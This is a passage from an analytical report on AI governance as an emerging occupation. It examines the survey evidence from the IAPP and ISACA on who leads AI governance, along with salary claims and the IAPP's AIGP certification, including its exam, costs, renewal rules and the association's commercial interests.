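The reports also count people as organisations. The "10 out of 671" are individual respondents, and two colleagues at one company could both have answered. Nearly two-thirds of respondents' organisations were headquartered in North America, which is another reason to be cautious about the answers to a question on EU law.

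EY, Credo AI and the IAPP have commercial interests in governance, since EY sells advice on it, Credo AI sells software for it, and the IAPP sells training. The IAPP's 2024 infographic reports that a third of respondents saw a lack of training and certification as a challenge, and directs readers to the IAPP's own certificate. These interests don't mean that anyone altered the numbers, and the unflattering ones, such as the 8% for hiring, were published. The interests are more likely to have influenced the headlines, such as the one about the better choice to lead.

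### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

*Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes a survey of IAPP members from April to June 2025, with 74 questions and more than 600 respondents in 45 countries. The subject had widened from privacy to digital governance as a whole. According to Captain Compliance's *IAPP’s 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*, the governance framework included privacy in 81% of organisations and AI governance in 68%. These percentages don't update the 22%, because a framework can cover both subjects while the IT department runs the AI part.

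*Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) addresses more directly who does the work. It covers more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries who answered 27 questions in March and April 2025. At least 77% of them held an IAPP certificate, so this sample also leans towards the association's customers. According to Captain Compliance's summary, 36% had AI responsibilities, and 98% of those people also worked in privacy.

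If that is right, AI governance was almost entirely a second job for the people in this sample. Median pay was $169,700 for people who worked in both fields, $151,800 for those who worked only in AI governance and $123,000 for those who worked only in privacy. The $151,800 figure is very weak evidence of what the job pays, because it would come from only about a dozen people in different countries (36% of 1,600 is 576, and 2% of 576 is about 12).

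The other pay comparisons need similar care. The infographic for the IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025–26* (2025) reports that people who had taken on extra digital governance duties earned 16% more than those who hadn't, and that holders of the IAPP's AI governance certificate earned 26% more than people with no certificate. Employers tend to give extra duties to senior staff, who already earn more. Location could also explain much of the difference, since median base pay was $190,000 in North America and $112,000 in Europe. Kanthasamy and Jones themselves say the certification results are not necessarily meant to prove cause and effect.

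The findings published in 2026 focus even less on staffing. *Digital Risk Report 2026* (LaLonde and Jones, 2026), released on 28 October, draws on that year's governance survey, interviews with senior leaders, companies' annual reports, and a poll in which nearly 600 professionals picked their top three digital risks from a list of 23. In the poll, 77% chose at least one risk inside their own organisation, such as outdated processes or too little budget. The public summary has no new figure for which department leads AI governance, so the split between privacy, legal and IT still dates from spring 2024, before many organisations had begun to use AI agents.

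The share of respondents who named AI governance among their organisation's top five privacy priorities rose from 20% in 2022 to 33% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. Over the same period, setting up a dedicated AI governance team became a less common priority. The IAPP's researchers infer that organisations were giving the work to existing teams, which fits the low hiring figure.

### ISACA's survey of privacy staff

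Whether existing privacy teams can absorb AI governance depends partly on their size. *State of Privacy 2026* (ISACA, 2026) surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. It is a useful comparison with the IAPP's surveys because ISACA's members come more from auditing and security than from law. But like the IAPP, ISACA surveyed its own community and sells certificates. The published findings describe the state of privacy teams and don't establish who leads AI governance.

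ISACA found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. Such a steep fall may partly reflect a different mix of respondents. The IAPP's 2024 survey had found that teams grew by an average of 5.7% over the previous 12 months, though most respondents reported no net change in team size. ISACA also reports that 65% of respondents found their job more stressful than five years before, and that the most common source of stress was the rapid evolution of technology, at 71%.

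ISACA's respondents seem less confident than the IAPP's, but this may be mostly because the IAPP's figure includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. Fewer than half of ISACA's respondents were very or completely confident that their privacy team could comply with new privacy laws. Of the IAPP's respondents, 91% were at least somewhat confident about privacy compliance, but only 21% were totally confident. The 67% for organisations where privacy leads AI governance also combines "somewhat" with "totally", so it may include many people who were only somewhat confident.

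ISACA's respondents reported worse shortages in technical privacy roles than in legal and compliance ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Data Privacy Teams Face Staffing Shortages and Budget Constraints, ISACA Warns*. A privacy office would need technical staff to test a scoring model or check what a document assistant can retrieve. To fill the gaps, privacy teams were retraining colleagues from other departments and using more contractors and consultants.

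## The AI Governance Center, the AIGP certification and the question of a profession

In the IAPP's surveys, organisations mostly gave AI governance to staff who already had another job. But the IAPP has spent more than three years building what a separate profession would need, above all a certification, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP).

There is no agreed test for whether an occupation is a profession, but people usually look for some or all of these marks:

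- a defined body of knowledge
- an entry test
- shared standards of work and conduct
- jobs that employers recognise by name
- in some cases a licence, without which nobody may practise

Medicine has all five. Privacy work lacks the licence, but the GDPR gives it a recognised job by requiring some organisations to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of the field. AI governance has a body of knowledge and an optional exam, but is weak on the rest.

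### From the Center to the exam

The IAPP aimed the AI Governance Center at its existing members. The IAPP (2023) announced it on 10 May as "a call to action for the privacy profession" and promised a newsletter, an annual conference, and a new course and certificate. Five of the 17 people on its first advisory board were chief privacy officers, at Microsoft, Google, IBM, eBay and the sports retailer Fanatics. The others included academics, lawyers and a NIST adviser.

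The online course went on sale on 2 October 2023. IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023) reports that more than 40 organisations promised to train more than 1,000 employees between them, or roughly 25 each. Ten days later, the IAPP (2023) appointed Casovan to run the Center. She had led the development of the Canadian government's policy for responsible AI, which the association calls the world's first such national policy.

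In March the IAPP (2024) announced the exam, and candidates first sat it on 4 April 2024, at the association's Global Privacy Summit.

That September the IAPP (2024) widened its mission to cover "the professions of privacy, AI governance and digital responsibility". It also officially dropped the full name behind its initials and opened a Cybersecurity Law Center. The plural "professions" suggests that the IAPP now sees AI governance as a profession alongside privacy, whereas in 2023 it had presented the work mainly as an opportunity for privacy staff. The title of its summit changed later, and Newman and Swift (2026) noted in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* that "privacy" was no longer the only descriptor.

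### What the AIGP tests

IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) divides the body of knowledge into four areas: the foundations of AI governance; the laws, standards and frameworks that apply to AI; governing the development of AI; and governing its deployment and use. The four areas contain 13 topics. Only one is explicitly about privacy law, though another, on the data used to train and test a model, would also be familiar to a privacy officer.

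The IAPP says much the same in its *AIGP Candidate Handbook 2023* (2023), in a version from 2024, which accepts that the two fields overlap but calls responsible AI "largely a discrete domain of knowledge". This is hard to reconcile with the association's other message, that privacy professionals have transferable expertise. Both could be true if privacy professionals mostly bring the ability to run a review and have to learn what it should cover.

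The outline of the subject is still changing. The 2024 handbook refers to seven areas of knowledge, and the current study guide has four. The IAPP may mostly have rearranged topics, but it had to do so within two years of the first exam.

The exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 count towards the score, and about 30% refer to case studies. Candidates get two and three-quarter hours plus a break, and can take the exam at a test centre or at home. Scores run from 100 to 500, and the pass mark is 300. The IAPP first decides how many right answers are enough to pass and then converts that number to 300, so a score of 300 does not mean 60% correct.

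The IAPP's online store page, *AIGP Exam*, lists the exam at $649 for members and $799 for everyone else. The exam has no prerequisites, and the study guide recommends at least 30 hours of preparation. In 2024 the IAPP also charged holders of its other certificates the lower retake price, $475 for members, which made the AIGP a cheap addition for privacy staff.

A certificate lasts two years. To renew it, the holder must earn 20 education credits, and non-members must also pay a $250 fee. Under the 2024 rules, a single conference can provide up to 12 credits, whether or not the IAPP runs it, so two conferences can be enough. Practical work, such as auditing AI systems or drafting policies, counts for at most seven credits, so a holder cannot renew through it alone.

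One sample question asks which three of five measures an organisation should track once a model is in use, and the options include data drift. Someone who passes should know that the bank with the credit-scoring model needs to watch for drift. But the exam doesn't test whether they can compare predicted with actual defaults or persuade the head of lending to switch the model off.

The IAPP's accounts of what the certificate proves vary a good deal. The March 2024 announcement says a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI, while the study guide promises "a fundamental understanding of AI governance". The study guide's claim is much closer to what a multiple-choice exam can measure. The handbook also says the exam assesses professional "competence and experience", but the claim about experience seems wrong, since people with none may take it.

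### How many people hold it

The large numbers reported for the AIGP mostly count course sales. When the IAPP announced in March 2024 that more than 4,000 people had signed up for the training, nobody had yet taken the exam. *AI governance professionals*, a later video page from Casovan, Brown and Ibeji, marks the 10,000th course sold. Some buyers never take the exam, and others fail it. The IAPP warns in its course description, *AI Governance Professional*, that taking the course doesn't guarantee a pass. People can also pass without buying the course.

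The IAPP has awarded 100,000 certifications, according to its *About* page, but that figure covers every certificate the association offers, and one person can hold several. White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that Tobey's certificate was in Canadian privacy law and that she had four others from the IAPP.

The IAPP's certification and "About" pages don't list the number of AIGP holders. The news site AlgeriaTech reports "fewer than 4,000" worldwide, citing a 2025 IAPP report. That figure is second-hand and old, and the number has probably grown since. The IAPP has more than 90,000 members, so if the figure was roughly right, fewer than one member in 20 held the certificate then.

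### The AI Governance Skills Framework

On 30 September 2026 the IAPP published the *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which Casovan had been drafting when Bracy interviewed her a year earlier. In her introduction, Casovan writes that AI governance work "is not just one thing" and is spread across many roles.

She drew on three kinds of evidence. The IAPP's surveys from 2023 to 2026 gave some idea of whether organisations were adding AI governance to existing jobs or creating new ones. Outside research came from the UK government, the trade body techUK and three non-profit groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which has studied how AI assurance (independent checking of AI systems) might become a profession. Between January and July 2026, the IAPP also collected public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work, from several regions and industries.

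The IAPP sorted AI governance work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. It then described the roles using a template that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had used for security jobs. Part I covers the executives who oversee AI governance and answer for it, and Part II profiles the professionals who do the work.

At the bank, for example, a lawyer might work out whether the scoring model needs a fundamental rights assessment, a risk manager might decide how much drift is acceptable, and a data scientist might measure it. Someone in assurance would then check that the data scientist had done so. These people need different training, and the bank would be unwise to expect one hire to have all of it.

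Under the framework, the answer to Bracy's question about skills depends on the role. The framework also undercuts the idea that AI governance is mainly an extension of privacy work, because privacy is not one of its eight types. A privacy officer could still fit under legal, risk or governance.

Job profiles show what employers ask for, which may be quite different from what people do once hired. The IAPP collected only profiles that mentioned AI governance, so they can't show how common such jobs are. In describing the method, Casovan doesn't say how many profiles there were. The count of eight depends on how the work was sorted, and someone else could reasonably have merged ethics with policy and arrived at seven.

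AI governance currently looks more like a set of specialisms that share some vocabulary than a single profession. Medicine is one profession despite its dozens of specialisms because surgeons and psychiatrists first qualify as doctors. AI governance has no shared qualification like this. A lawyer who works on it at a bank qualified as a lawyer, a data scientist probably has a degree in statistics, and neither needed the AIGP to get the job.

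Casovan writes that the types of work in AI governance are becoming clearer but that organisations label and structure the roles differently. She hopes to match the profiles to a standard such as the EU's e-Competence Framework, which classifies IT workers' skills, but says the market has to mature first.

### Standards and licences

AI governance has shared standards, but they mostly apply to organisations. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, set out what they should do. Neither gives anyone the power to discipline an individual who does the work badly.

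The AIGP handbook lists three grounds for revoking a certificate: an unpaid maintenance fee, an unpaid membership fee and missing education credits. None of these covers knowingly approving a biased system, whereas a medical board can strike off a doctor who harms patients. The IAPP's general rules for all its certificates may add other grounds.

Nobody needs a licence to govern AI, and the EU's AI Act creates no post equivalent to the data protection officer. The lack of a required post probably matters more to employers than the lack of a licence. A company that must appoint a data protection officer has to find someone who knows the subject, and it can easily ask for a certificate. Companies that have to manage the risks of AI can divide the work however they like.

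On IAPP's *AI governance* page, eight of the 18 current members of the Center's advisory board list the AIGP after their names. Those who don't include professors, a Singaporean regulator and a lawyer at OpenAI. In a licensed profession, by contrast, most of the people who shape the entry requirements would have met those requirements themselves.

### The argument over certification

The best argument for the AIGP is that it gives people from different fields a common language. Lawyers and engineers use words such as "training" and "bias" differently, and a review goes badly when nobody notices the difference. Hughes made this case when the course came out, and the IAPP quotes him on the importance of "a common body of knowledge" and "a shared language for AI governance". Thirty hours of study is probably enough to learn that language, but far too little to make anyone an expert.

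Certificates can also help employers choose between applicants. If the bank gets 40 applications from lawyers, auditors and data scientists, it can use the AIGP to identify some applicants who have learned what an impact assessment is for and which laws apply. Caitlyn Tobey, who received the 100,000th certificate, told the IAPP that employers value its certificates as "a benchmark of competency". But she was talking about privacy certificates, which have had much longer to build a reputation.

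Training Camp sells exam courses, but its *AIGP Certification* advises readers to treat the IAPP's figure for the higher pay of AIGP holders "as a signal rather than a promise".

Critics can fairly say that the field is too young to certify. The first exam took place in April 2024, before the AI Act entered into force, and EU lawmakers have since amended the Act. Someone who passed that exam can renew the certificate with conference credits and never take another test. The IAPP could reply that privacy law changes too, and that continuing education exists for this reason. This reply is weakened by the slower pace of change in privacy rules, and by the fact that few people would trust a two-year-old understanding of AI systems themselves.

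No published study seems to show that organisations with AIGP holders catch more biased models or have fewer incidents. The effect of certification would be hard to isolate, because organisations that pay for certificates probably also have larger budgets for everything else.

Outside accreditation would partly answer doubts about the exam's quality. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States checks certifiers against ISO 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* page lists four of its privacy certificates but not the AIGP, and its *Certification* page had the same list in September 2026. The IAPP explains in a profile titled *The International Association of Privacy Professionals* that two of its smaller privacy certificates lacked enough test data for accreditation. The same may be true of the AIGP, but the IAPP doesn't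 say so there. Accreditation is possible in this field, at least for narrower subjects. The certification company TRECCERT says ANAB has accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001.

The IAPP's commercial interest is harder to deal with, because the association both measures the demand for AI governance staff and sells the training. At the course's launch, Hughes said that 60% of organisations had or expected to have an AI governance function, while 20% had a designated AI governance professional, and he called the difference a "workforce gap". Part of that gap consisted of organisations that only expected to have a function.

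The IAPP is a non-profit that gets most of its money from what it sells. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a summary of its tax filings, shows revenue of $71.3 million in 2024, 89% of it from program services. According to Cause IQ's *Program areas at International Association of Privacy Professionals*, these include training and certification, publications and events. The filings don't show how much the AIGP brings in. If 4,000 people paid for the exam, the fees would come to about $3 million over more than one year, a small part of the total. Courses, conference tickets and the official textbook, IAPP's *AI Governance*, which costs $95, would add to that.

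The handbook says that separate groups of experts developed the exam and the course, to keep the exam impartial, and it encourages candidates to study from a variety of sources. This responds well to the concern that the IAPP sells the answers to its own test, but it doesn't address the concern that the IAPP has a reason to find a shortage of trained people.

Its main rival, ISACA, has the same problem because it also surveys the field and sells courses. ISACA will launch its own AI governance certificate in early 2027 and is already taking applications for a trial version, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026).

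The two organizations have worked in opposite orders, however. The IAPP began with a general exam for everyone from data scientists to lawyers, and described the separate roles two and a half years later. ISACA began with separate certificates in AI audit, AI security management and AI risk, and is adding governance last, which its strategy chief, Chris Dimitriadis, calls "an umbrella" over them. ISACA's order fits the Skills Framework better. An employer who needs someone to audit a scoring model would learn more from a certificate in AI audit than from a general one, provided the audit exam is good.
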